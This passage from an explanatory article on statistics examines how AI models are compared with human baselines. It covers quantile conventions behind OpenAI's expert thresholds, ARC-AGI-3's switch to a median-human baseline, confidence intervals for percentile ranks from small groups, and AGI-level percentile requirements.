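The same card has a much closer case in its appendix. GPT-6 Luna, another model in the family, scored 38.6 percent, only 2.2 points above the threshold. Suppose again that the tenth expert scored 36.4, and that the eleventh scored 42. Type 6 then gives

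36.4 + 0.4 × (42 − 36.4) = 38.64

and Luna fails by a hair. A gap of that size is nothing unusual near the top of a small group; in the invented example, the corresponding gap is seven points. Under type 8, the eleventh expert would need to have scored above 47.4 for Luna to fail. Under the stricter textbook wording, anything above 38.6 would be enough.

If OpenAI used type 6, Luna passes under all nine definitions, because type 6 gives the highest threshold for the 80th percentile of twelve people. If it used NumPy's default, the tenth expert scored at least 36.4, and Luna could fail under type 6 with a gap of 5.5 points or less. Whether Luna passes could therefore depend on the definition, though there is no evidence that it does.

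The 36.4 percent threshold is weak evidence that OpenAI interpolated. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so 56 correct answers would score 35.9 percent and 57 would score 36.5 percent. If every expert answered every question and there was no partial credit, no single expert could have scored 36.4 percent, and OpenAI must have interpolated, which would rule out types 1 to 3. But each expert may have answered only some of the questions, and 12 correct answers out of 33, for instance, also make 36.4 percent.

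OpenAI treats Luna as High as well, so the practical stakes were low. The threshold has stayed at 36.4 percent since at least the GPT-5.2 card, so how OpenAI first calculated it doesn't affect comparisons between the company's models. OpenAI has said that it may retire TroubleshootingBench because models could be approaching the limit of what the test can measure, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still includes the test.

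#### A possible tie on the tacit knowledge test

Before accounting for refusals, Astra scored 63.33 percent on the tacit knowledge test. The 80th-percentile expert in the GPT-5.2 card scored 63 percent, so Astra seems to be ahead of that older baseline by a third of a percentage point. This is the closest of all the comparisons, though OpenAI no longer makes it.

The test has 60 questions, so an expert with 38 correct answers would score 63.33 percent, which a card would round to 63. Astra may therefore have tied with the 80th-percentile expert instead of beating them. If the 63 is an interpolated value, the threshold could be anywhere from 62.5 to just under 63.5, which could put it above or below Astra's score. Another quantile definition could move it further, and the cards do not give the number of experts or their scores. Astra's score after adjustment for refusals, 90 percent, is far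 above the threshold under any plausible definition, so here too the treatment of refusals matters more than the choice of definition.

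## How ARC-AGI-3 changed its human baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI systems, has published the rule behind its human baseline, unlike OpenAI with its expert thresholds. In April 2026 it changed that rule for its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, so that an AI system now has to match a mid-ranked player from a panel of about ten people instead of the second-best.

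### The test and its score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones build on earlier ones. The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each.

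The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), bases the score on the number of actions an AI needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum. With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100 percent and one that takes 20 scores 25 percent. The squaring makes blind trial and error expensive. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

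A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights in a six-level game rising from 1/21 for the first level to 6/21 for the last. The overall score is the average across games.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, the human baseline h for each level was the second-lowest number of actions that anyone on the panel had needed, and the maximum level score was 100 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation left out the best player to avoid using an exceptional run as the standard. Three weeks later, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the maximum level score to 115 percent.

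### Five players and one AI

Both baselines are order statistics of the number of actions people took to complete a level, where fewer is better. The old baseline was x(2), the second-lowest count. If m people completed the level, the new baseline is x(k), where k is m/2 + 1, rounded down.

Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 12, 16, 22 and 30 actions, and an AI takes 20. (These numbers are invented.) The old baseline is 12 and the new one is 16:

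old rule: (12/20)² = 36 percent

new rule: (16/20)² = 64 percent

The AI's score rises by 28 points although it played no differently. The table gives the level score for other numbers of actions.

| AI's actions | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 115 |
| 16 | 56 | 100 |
| 20 | 36 | 64 |
| 40 | 9 | 16 |
| 80 | 2 | 4 |
| Level not completed | 0 | 0 |

The change matters most for an AI that plays about as well as the median person. In official tests, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The limit here is 80 actions, so the lowest score above zero is 4 percent.

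### Medians with an even number of players

The median of five finishers is the third, but four finishers have two middle players, so the foundation has to choose one or average their counts. If the fifth person in the example gives up, the counts are 10, 12, 16 and 22, and the AI still takes 20.

| Median of four | Baseline | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 12 | 36 |
| Ordinary (average of the two) | 14 | 49 |
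| Upper | 16 | 64 |

ARC Prize's scoring documentation specifies the upper median, and gives third place among four finishers as an example. "Upper" refers to the number of actions, so it means the slower of the two middle players, and it is the most lenient of the three choices. On a test where high scores are good, the upper median would be the stricter choice. (In the invented group of twelve experts, the two middle scores are equal, so the choice makes no difference.)

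If the foundation had chosen the lower median, the baseline would not have changed on levels with four finishers, because the lower median of four players is the second-best player. On levels with two or three finishers, the upper median is also the second-best player, so the old and new baselines are the same.

### Reasons and objections

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. The first was luck. On at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. When the baseline is close to the best human result, an AI can lose much of its score through one unlucky guess.

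The median is also less sensitive to one exceptional player. If a sixth person completes the example level in 9 actions, the second-best count falls from 12 to 10, and the AI's score under the old rule drops from 36 to 25 percent. The upper median stays at 16. But the median is more sensitive to slow finishers. If the sixth person instead takes 35 actions, the upper median rises from 16 to 22 and the AI's score rises from 64 percent to the maximum of 115 percent, while the old baseline stays at 12. An ordinary median would put the baseline at 19 and the score at 90 percent.

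The median also keeps roughly the same meaning as the panel grows, an advantage the foundation doesn't mention. The second-best player, by contrast, beats 80 percent of a panel of ten but 96 percent of a panel of 54, the number who played one of the public games.

The second reason concerned the cap. A player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level and still fall short of 100 percent because of one poor level. Take a six-level game in which an AI does very well except on level 3, where it scores 10 percent. Under the old cap, its game score is

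(18 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 21 = 87.1 percent

With the new cap, the five good levels can score 115 percent each:

(18 × 115 + 3 × 10) / 21 = 100 percent

An AI can therefore get a perfect game score although it needed more than three times the baseline number of actions on one level. ARC Prize's post describes a score of 100 percent as meaning that the AI matched the median human on every level, which is not quite true under the new cap. A perfect score does require completing every level, because a separate cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. (The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow level scores of 132 percent. The text of the report and the scoring documentation both give the maximum as 115.)

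Critics of the first version objected most to the launch announcement's comparison, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%" (ARC Prize, 2026). The human figure meant that at least two people had completed every game. The AI figure was an efficiency score relative to the second-best player on each level, and most people would also score well below 100 on that scale. The new baseline narrows this mismatch but doesn't remove it. If ten people try the invented level and only the original five finish, the average for all ten is 30 percent under the old rule and 41 percent under the new one.

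The critics' other complaints apply to both versions. Squaring makes a moderately inefficient AI look very weak, and the cap hides how far a strong one exceeds human performance. An AI reaches the cap once it uses about 7 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. In one run on the public games, the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) matched or beat the baseline on 66 percent of the levels it completed and reached the cap on 62 percent, so it got the same score on nearly every level where it beat the baseline.

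### Why scores rose by only half a point

ARC Prize put the combined effect of the two changes at 0.5 percentage points. That is far less than the 28 points in the example, but the best models scored below 1 percent at the time. They failed to complete most levels, which score zero whatever the baseline is. The levels they did complete were often early ones, which carry little weight.

Suppose the invented level is the first of six, and the AI completes no other level in that game. Its game score rises from 36/21 = 1.7 percent to 64/21 = 3.0 percent. If it completes no levels in nine other games, its overall score rises from 0.17 to 0.30 percent. This is a relative increase of more than three quarters, but a rise of only 0.13 percentage points. An AI that completed every level at the same pace would have gained 28 percentage points.

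The foundation says that human scores rose by the same marginal amount, which is harder to explain because the ten people in the example gain 11 points on average. The post gives no breakdown, but it mentions nearly a million scorecards from the public games. If most came from weak AI agents, those agents would dominate an average over all players.

Published scores from before and after the change don't isolate its effect either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37 percent in The Decoder's launch article and 0.40 percent in the foundation's report of 20 April. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25 to 0.50 percent, moving from third place to first, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 percent. A higher baseline or cap can't lower a score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as a new run or a different setting.

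### Counting only the people who finished

The new baseline is the median of the people who completed a level, so it excludes the many players who did not. The foundation's table for the 25 public games covers 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 percent) reached the end of the game. Only six of the games were finished by more than half of their players.

The effect is largest in a game called bp35, where two of 14 players completed the last level. The "median human" baseline for that level is the upper median of the finishers, which is the slower of the two. That player ranked second among all 14 and did better than 12 of them, or 86 percent. In another game, r11l, all ten players finished, so the "median human" for the last level is the sixth-best player, who did better than only 40 percent.

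The baseline can also change within a single game. Ten people played ka59, and the table shows how many completed each level. The last column counts players who never reached a level as having done worse than those who completed it, and assumes no ties.

| Level of ka59 | Completed it | Old baseline | New baseline | Share of the ten whom the new baseline player beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2nd | 4th | 60% |
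| 2 to 5 | 5 | 2nd | 3rd | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 2nd | 3rd | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 2nd | 2nd | 80% |

The standard rises as players drop out, and it is highest on the levels with the most weight. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, so the April change did not affect that level's baseline.

If the baseline counted everyone, then on a level that most of the panel failed to complete, the median player would have no action count to use as h, and an AI that completed the level in any number of actions would have beaten the median. Counting only the people who finish is a reasonable way to get a usable number, but it also makes the test harder for the AI, because those people are probably better at the game than those who don't finish. Patience also affects who finishes. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes, and participants got just five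 dollars extra for each game they solved.

The official sources agree that a level's baseline includes people who completed that level but not the whole game. The scoring section of the foundation's report defines the baseline as the upper median, but a later section still has the definition from the first version, the second-best playthrough, and states that official scores use it. The current documentation confirms the upper median.

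The size of the panel is less clear. According to the report, exactly ten people tested each game, but only five of the 25 public games have ten attempts in the published table. Most have between 11 and 15, and one has 54. If the foundation used only ten of the attempts for each baseline, the places in the table for ka59 still hold, but the figure for bp35 could change. Anyone can recompute the public baselines from the recordings the foundation released. But official scores come from 55 separate games that the foundation designed to be harder and keeps private. If fewer people finished those, their baselines will be closer to the second-best player's result.

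### GPT-6 Astra and the "median human"

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to beat this baseline on nearly every level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The result would probably have been similar under the old baseline. In the five-player example, 51.7 percent below the median is about 8 actions, which is fewer than the best person took.

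The foundation's summary compares Astra with "the median tested human", but its analysis specifies the median among players who completed the level. On each level where Astra beat the baseline, it did better than at least half of the players who finished, and therefore at least half of those who tried. Where few players finished, it did better than nearly everyone who tried. Beating the baseline in bp35 would put an AI ahead of 13 of 14 players. The 96 percent is a share of levels, so it doesn't mean Astra outperformed 96 percent of people.

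The median human is also a different person from level to level. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a model play the games from images. With it, Claude Opus 5 completed the public games in 7,302 actions, 57.4 percent fewer than a human total of 17,135. That total combines the baselines for separate levels, so it needn't match any one participant's count, and most human attempts didn't reach the end of the game.

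A run that takes fewer actions can still cost more. The Astra run behind the 96 percent figure cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

That run used the Provider Adapter, a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In the Standard setup, which is the same for all companies, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The choice of setup changes scores far more than the April change did. The table gives the best scores for Astra from ARC Prize and the later results that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

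| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard setup. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2 and 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, without naming the setup. These are presumably adapter scores, because the figures it lists for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those models' adapter scores.

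Comparing scores from different setups can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol had used the Standard setup. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that setup, a gain of 55 percentage points rather than 92.

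## Measuring how much a small group can show

ARC Prize's panels of about ten players and OpenAI's groups of 12 to 36 scientists stand in for much larger populations. A reader who learns that a model beat 83 percent of 12 experts usually wants to know how it compares with experts in general, and results from 12 people allow only a rough estimate of that.

### From twelve experts to a profession

Suppose the invented twelve experts are a random sample from a large profession, and let p be the share of the whole profession that the model would beat. Each expert in the sample then has probability p of scoring below the model. The probability that the model beats exactly ten of the twelve is

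66 × p¹⁰ × (1 − p)²

where 66 is the number of ways to choose the two experts who do better. This is the *binomial* distribution, the same one that describes heads in a series of coin tosses.

A confidence interval collects the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the result. The *exact* interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts each end at the point where a result at least as extreme would have a 2.5 percent chance. For the lower end, that means solving

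P(10 or more beaten) = 66p¹⁰(1 − p)² + 12p¹¹(1 − p) + p¹² = 0.025

If p is 50 percent, the sum is 79/4096, or 1.9 percent, so 50 is slightly too low. If p is 55 percent, the sum is 4.2 percent, which is too high. The solution is 51.6 percent. The upper end comes from the opposite tail:

P(10 or fewer beaten) = 1 − 12p¹¹(1 − p) − p¹² = 0.025

Here 95 percent gives 11.8 percent and 98 percent gives 2.3, and the solution is 97.9 percent.

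The model's score of 36 therefore puts it ahead of somewhere between 52 and 98 percent of the profession, so it could be barely better than the typical expert or better than almost all of them. The "95 percent" means that if many evaluators each recruited their own twelve experts, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true share.

A model's percentile has no sampling error when the reference group is the whole population of interest, as when the model is ranked against all 630 competitors at the 2025 mathematics olympiad to find its percentile among them.

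### Choosing an interval

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the *Wald* interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share:

0.833 ± 1.96 × √(0.833 × 0.167 / 12) = 0.833 ± 0.211

The upper end of the interval is 104 percent, which is impossible. For a model that beats all twelve experts, the Wald formula gives 100 percent plus or minus zero. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the share of Wald intervals that contain the true value "chaotic" and found that the usual textbook advice on when the formula is safe is misleading. For small groups, they recommended the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior.

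The Wilson interval keeps every p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors, but it calculates the standard error from p itself instead of from the observed share. With z = 1.96, the result is

[B + z²/2 ± z√(B(n − B)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

which for ten out of twelve is 75.2 percent plus or minus 20.1 points. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution worth half an expert beaten and half an expert not beaten, adds the real results, and takes the middle 95 percent of the updated distribution. (Laplace's rule, from the section on counting, starts with one whole expert of each kind.)

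| Interval (95%) | 10 of 12 beaten | 12 of 12 beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 62.2 to 104.4 | 100 to 100 |
| Exact | 51.6 to 97.9 | 73.5 to 100 |
| Wilson | 55.2 to 95.3 | 75.8 to 100 |
| Jeffreys | 56.4 to 96.4 | 81.5 to 100 |

The exact interval is the widest of the three usable ones because it guarantees at least 95 percent coverage for every possible p. The number of experts beaten is a whole number, so the coverage can't be exactly 95 percent and is usually higher. Park and Leemis show the same pattern for three successes in ten, where the exact interval runs from 6.7 to 65.2 percent and the Wilson interval from 10.8 to 60.3 percent. The exact interval also needs more participants to reach a given precision, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how many more.

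For a safety claim, the guarantee may justify the wider interval. For describing a result, the Wilson interval is a sensible default. A reader can work out a version of it by hand by adding two imaginary experts who lose to the model and two who beat it, then applying the Wald formula with 2 in place of 1.96. A model that beat 10 of 12 experts is then treated as having beaten 12 of 16, which gives 75 percent plus or minus 22 points.

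A larger group narrows the interval considerably. Anthropic's biology evaluation had a group of 57 people, and a model that beat 51 of them would have a Wilson interval of 79 to 95 percent.

### A method from the clinic

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare a patient's score with those of a sample of healthy people. Crawford, Garthwaite and Slick (2009), in *Proposed reporting standards for percentile norms in neuropsychology*, separate two kinds of uncertainty about a percentile rank. The first, which they call avoidable, arises because published norms often don't state whether they use the below, at-or-below or midpoint rule. The second is unavoidable because the clinician wants to know the patient's standing in the population but has only a sample. However, this uncertainty can be quantified.

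They prefer the midpoint rule but think it matters more that the field settle on one rule than which rule it chooses. Their free program for a single score takes the number of people who scored lower, the number who scored the same, and the total number of people, and returns a percentile rank with a 95 percent interval. The accompanying program for whole tables of norms offers Bayesian and classical interval limits, which agree closely.

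Asking for the number of ties separately matters for a model that scores 25 in the twelve-expert example, where five experts scored lower and two scored the same. A rough calculation counts the two ties as one expert beaten, which gives six of twelve, or 50 percent. The Jeffreys formula then gives an interval of 24 to 76. The three tie rules put this model at 42, 50 and 58, a range about a third as wide as the interval.

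### Where the tenth expert stands

The same reasoning works for an expert threshold. Before the test, nobody knows what share of the profession the tenth-lowest of twelve experts will outscore. Call that share u. For u to be 70 percent or less, at least ten of the twelve must come from the bottom 70 percent of the profession, and the probability of that is the sum used above for the lower end of the exact interval, with 0.7 in place of p. Differentiating the sum gives the probability density of u:

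660 × u⁹ × (1 − u)²

This is a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 3. In general, if scores don't tie, the population standing of the k-th lowest of n people follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, however scores are distributed in the population.

For the tenth of twelve experts, the middle 95 percent of this distribution runs from 51.6 to 94.5 percent. An evaluator who uses the tenth expert's score of 34 as the "80th percentile" may have picked someone in the middle of the profession or someone near the top. The model scored between the tenth and eleventh experts, so its exact interval runs from the tenth expert's lower limit, also 51.6, to the eleventh expert's upper limit.

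The mean of the Beta distribution is k/(n + 1), the formula behind PERCENTRANK.EXC and type 6. The same result follows from counting the places where a new expert could rank. Twelve experts ordered from lowest to highest leave thirteen gaps, including one at each end, and a thirteenth expert is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten of the gaps are below the tenth expert, so the newcomer scores lower than that expert with probability 10/13, or 76.9 percent. Therefore n + 1 is the right denominator for predicting how often new experts will fall below a threshold, averaged over all the groups the evaluator might have recruited.

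The median-based type 8 allows for the lopsided shape of this distribution, which matters most at the ends of the group. The top expert of twelve has a mean standing of 92.3 percent but a median standing of 94.4, so in well over half of all groups the top expert stands higher than the n + 1 formula suggests. Unlike the mean, the median also carries over from standings to scores. If an expert's median standing is 78.4 percent, the expert's median score is the score at 78.4 percent of the population, even if the evaluator rescales the test. For twelve people, the two approaches differ by about two points, while the 95 percent range is 43 points.

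The uncertainty looks worse in units of score. Let Q again be the score that 80 percent of the profession falls below. The seventh-lowest expert, who scored 25, is below Q with 98 percent probability, so 25 is a reasonable lower limit. There is a 6.9 percent chance that all twelve experts are below Q, so even the top score of 46 can't serve as the upper limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. The range from 25 to 46 has 91 percent confidence. An evaluator needs at least 17 experts before the highest score can be the upper limit of a 95 percent interval. The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's twelve-expert threshold if it is meant to represent biologists in general.

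### Beating everyone

A model that beats all twelve experts has an observed rank of 100 percent, and the upper end of its interval is 100 too. The lower end is the p for which twelve wins out of twelve would have a 2.5 percent chance:

p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/12) = 73.5 percent

A model at the 90th percentile of the profession would beat all twelve experts 28 percent of the time, so beating all twelve is weak evidence that a model ranks above the 90th percentile.

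Evaluators who want to show that a model is *above* some level need only the lower confidence limit, so they can put the whole 5 percent error probability on that side. If the model beats all twelve people in a group, the one-sided lower limit is 0.05^(1/12), or 77.9 percent. If it beats all 36 experts, the number on SecureBio's virology test, the limit is 92.0 percent, and with 57 it is 94.9 percent. A "100th percentile" result against 36 experts is therefore compatible with losing to one in thirteen experts in the wider population.

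Turning the formula round gives the smallest group that can support a given claim. To show with one-sided 95 percent confidence that a model is above the 90th percentile, n must satisfy

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first happens at n = 29. For the 99th percentile, it takes 299 people. In both cases the model has to beat every one of them, and if even one person does better, the evaluator needs a larger group.

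| To show the model is above the | All beaten | All but one beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 5 | 8 |
| 80th percentile | 14 | 22 |
| 90th percentile | 29 | 46 |
| 95th percentile | 59 | 93 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 473 |

(An evaluator should fix the size of the group beforehand. Recruiting until the numbers look right makes a false pass more likely than 5 percent.)

At these minimum group sizes, a model above the threshold will often fail the test. A model at the 95th percentile is above the 90th, but it has only a 23 percent chance of beating all 29 people in a random group. A model at the 99th has a 75 percent chance. An evaluator who wants a fair test of a model slightly above the threshold has to recruit several times the minimum.

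### Percentiles in definitions of AGI

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use percentiles this high. The best known is the Levels of AGI framework from *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023). Its "Emerging" level compares a system with an unskilled human, and the four levels above that have percentages attached.

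| Level | Requirement | Smallest group, all beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | 5 |
| 3, Expert | at least 90th percentile | 29 |
| 4, Exceptional | at least 99th percentile | 299 |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | no sample is enough |

The current revision of the paper renames Level 4, originally called "Virtuoso", but keeps its number. *Skilled* means that people have the ability in question. For English writing, the reference group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of reference group alone can move a system up or down a level, since the 99th percentile of everyone who can write English is much easier to reach than the 99th percentile of novelists.

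*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the thresholds as a benchmark for AI agents. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates several definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute. It gives the framework only partial credit on one criterion because the mapping from percentiles to levels "requires further specification". The group sizes in the table are part of that missing specification. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and left open what proportion of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100 percent.

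No random sample can establish Level 5. After beating a million randomly chosen people, a model could still lose to about three in every million, or roughly 25,000 people worldwide. A better test is to compare the model with the best performers. Chess ratings identify the strongest players, and a program that reliably beats them will beat the rest. Morris and colleagues list the chess program Stockfish at Level 5 on this kind of evidence. They also list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they judge that it does better than the world's top scientists. Level 5 is hardest to establish for skills such as everyday reasoning or social judgement, where nobody keeps a ranking and the best person in the world is unknown.

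In a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to a system and a large sample of people, then calculating the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Unlike the reference group in the Levels framework, this sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and its members need no particular skill. They write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could "match almost anyone from the human sample".

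Passing all ten tests is hard even for a system that is above the 99th percentile on every faculty. Suppose a system is at the 99.9th percentile on each one, and the evaluator recruits the minimum of 299 people. The system has a 74 percent chance of beating all of them on any one faculty, but only a 5 percent chance of doing so on all ten if the results are independent. With 1,000 people, the system can lose to up to four on each faculty and still be shown to be above the 99th percentile.

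Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but objected that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The uncertainty about the top person's percentile in the population is easy to quantify. With 300 people, the Beta distribution puts that percentile between 98.8 and 99.99. But the sample can't show how much higher the best scores in the population are, because nobody in the sample got them. The researchers do ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty, and name the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers as the main sources. They don't list the size of the human sample, although at the 99th percentile it can easily matter as much as the others.

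### Using the scores themselves

Everything so far has used only the number of people beaten. An evaluator who is willing to assume a shape for the population's scores can also use the distances between them. Crawford and Howell (1998) developed the standard method for clinicians in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived From Small Samples*. It assumes a normal distribution and calculates

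t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

where x is the individual's score and s is the standard deviation of the group. The mean of the twelve experts is 26.33 and the standard deviation is 10.19, so for the model

t = (36 − 26.33) / (10.19 × 1.041) = 0.911

A t distribution with n − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom has 80.9 percent of its area below 0.911, which puts the model at about the 81st percentile. Treating the sample's mean and standard deviation as the population's would give 82.9. The corrected result is lower because twelve people are too few to estimate the mean or standard deviation very precisely.

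A later version of the program adds confidence limits, which for this model are about the 60th and 95th percentiles. That interval is 35 points wide, compared with 46 for the exact binomial method. The program's method also distinguishes scores that a count treats as equal. Scores of 35 and 40 both beat ten experts, but they rank at the 78th and 89th percentiles. The method can also rank a model that beats every expert, placing a score of 50 at the 98th percentile.

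The drawback of this method is that it assumes the scores are normally distributed. If the top expert had scored 86 instead of 46, the model would still beat ten of twelve, and the binomial interval would be unchanged. But the mean would rise to 29.7, the standard deviation would nearly double to 19.5, and the model would fall from the 81st percentile to the 62nd because of one expert who was already ahead of it. Twelve scores are too few to show whether such an outlier is a fluke or a sign that the population has a long upper tail. One simple check is to repeat the calculation on the logarithms of the scores, which suits skewed data better. For the original twelve scores, this also gives the 81st percentile, which is mildly reassuring.

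Clinical researchers face this problem with tests that most healthy people find easy, where scores cluster near the maximum. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, which used groups of about 20 healthy people, warns that such extreme distributions considerably increase false positives when the group has 20 or fewer people. Tests built to be hard for specialists produce the reverse, with many scores near zero.

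In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use a normal curve to compare AI systems with people across different skills. Their example is the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest on which human participants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, or 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, which they translate into roughly the top 3 percent of human experts.

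The AIME has 15 questions, each worth one point. On the same curve, nearly 4 percent of participants would score below zero and 0.6 percent would score above 15. Those errors are small in the middle of the range but large compared with the 2 or 3 percent that the result is about. The second example is ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning test with a human mean of 64.2 percent and a standard deviation of 22.8. A perfect score is 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, so this method could not place any system past the 94th percentile, even if no human had ever matched its perfect score. The researchers use both tests only to illustrate their method. Still, thousands of students take the AIME each year, and with the full distribution of their scores, an evaluator could find a system's percentile by counting instead of using a curve.

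For a group of twelve, the parametric figure is a useful check on the count. If the two are close, as they are here, assuming normality has little effect on the result. If they are far apart, it is safer to report the count, with its wide interval.

### Error in the model's own score

The intervals above treat the model's 36 percent as exact. If the test has 100 questions and the evaluator regards them as a sample of all the questions that might have been asked, the standard error of the score is

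√(0.36 × 0.64 / 100) = 4.8 points

so the model's long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 45. A score of 27 beats seven of the twelve experts and a score of 45 beats eleven, which moves the rank from 58 to 92 percent before any doubt about the experts comes in. With 400 questions, the range shrinks to 31 to 41 and the rank to between 75 and 83 percent. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the experts answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set would have raised their scores as well.

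Crawford and Garthwaite (2009), in *Percentiles please*, recommend expressing this kind of error in percentile ranks too, and supply programs that do so for two widely used intelligence tests. Their limits reflect uncertainty in the patient's own score, which is the main source of doubt when the norms come from thousands of people. A model that has answered thousands of questions may be compared with only a dozen experts, so the main uncertainty is then about the comparison group, which is what the limits for small samples reflect.

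Errors in the experts' scores don't cancel out either. Luck spreads the scores further apart than the experts' abilities, so a precisely measured model ranks closer to the middle than it would on ability. If luck accounts for 30 percent of the variance in the twelve experts' scores, a model that a normal curve places at the 83rd percentile of scores would be at about the 87th percentile of ability.

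An evaluator can combine the sources of uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws twelve experts at random from the twelve, with repeats allowed, draws a new set of the model's runs in the same way, recalculates the rank, and repeats this thousands of times. The bootstrap fails when every run beats all twelve experts, which is the case where people most want it. Every resampled run then also beats every resampled expert, so the bootstrap gives 100 percent with no uncertainty.

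### When the experts are not a random sample

Evaluators rarely draw experts at random from a profession. They recruit colleagues, people who answer an advertisement, and people who have time. The formulas above don't account for the bias this can introduce, and recruiting more people the same way doesn't remove it.

Suppose half of a profession is senior and half junior, and the model beats 70 percent of the seniors and 95 percent of the juniors, so it beats 82.5 percent of the profession overall. If nine in ten recruits are junior because seniors have less time to take part, the expected result is 92.5 percent at any sample size. With 1,200 recruits, the confidence interval extends only about 1.5 points either side of 92.5, even though that figure is ten points too high. An evaluator who knows the true mix can correct the error by calculating the model's percentile rank within each half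 and averaging the two, but a sample of twelve would include only about one senior to represent half the profession.

Skewed recruitment can also make a result stronger than the formulas suggest. The twelve human finalists at AtCoder's 2026 algorithm contest were among the best competitive programmers in the world. OpenAI's system beat all of them, but treating them as twelve random programmers would support only the claim that it is above the 74th percentile of programmers. The interval is calculated correctly, but for the wrong population. In cases like this, it makes more sense to describe the human group and report how many of them the system beat.

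### Convention and chance compared

In the table below, a model beats the same share of people in each of three invented groups and ties with nobody. The gap between conventions is 1/(n + 1), as in the section on counting, and the intervals are Wilson intervals.

| | 10 of 12 | 100 of 120 | 1,000 of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between conventions | 7.7 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 95% interval | 55.2 to 95.3 | 75.7 to 88.9 | 81.1 to 85.3 |
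| Width of interval | 40.1 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Width divided by gap | 5 | 16 | 51 |

The gap between conventions shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the width of the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Sampling error is already larger than the gap with twelve people, and the ratio between them increases as the group grows.

When many scores are tied, the choice of tie rule can matter more than sampling error if the group is large. On the four-question test, it moves the percentile of a model with a perfect score by up to 16.7 points, however many people take part. That is less than half the width of the sampling interval with twelve people, but four times the width with 1,200.

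## Reporting a percentile and checking someone else's

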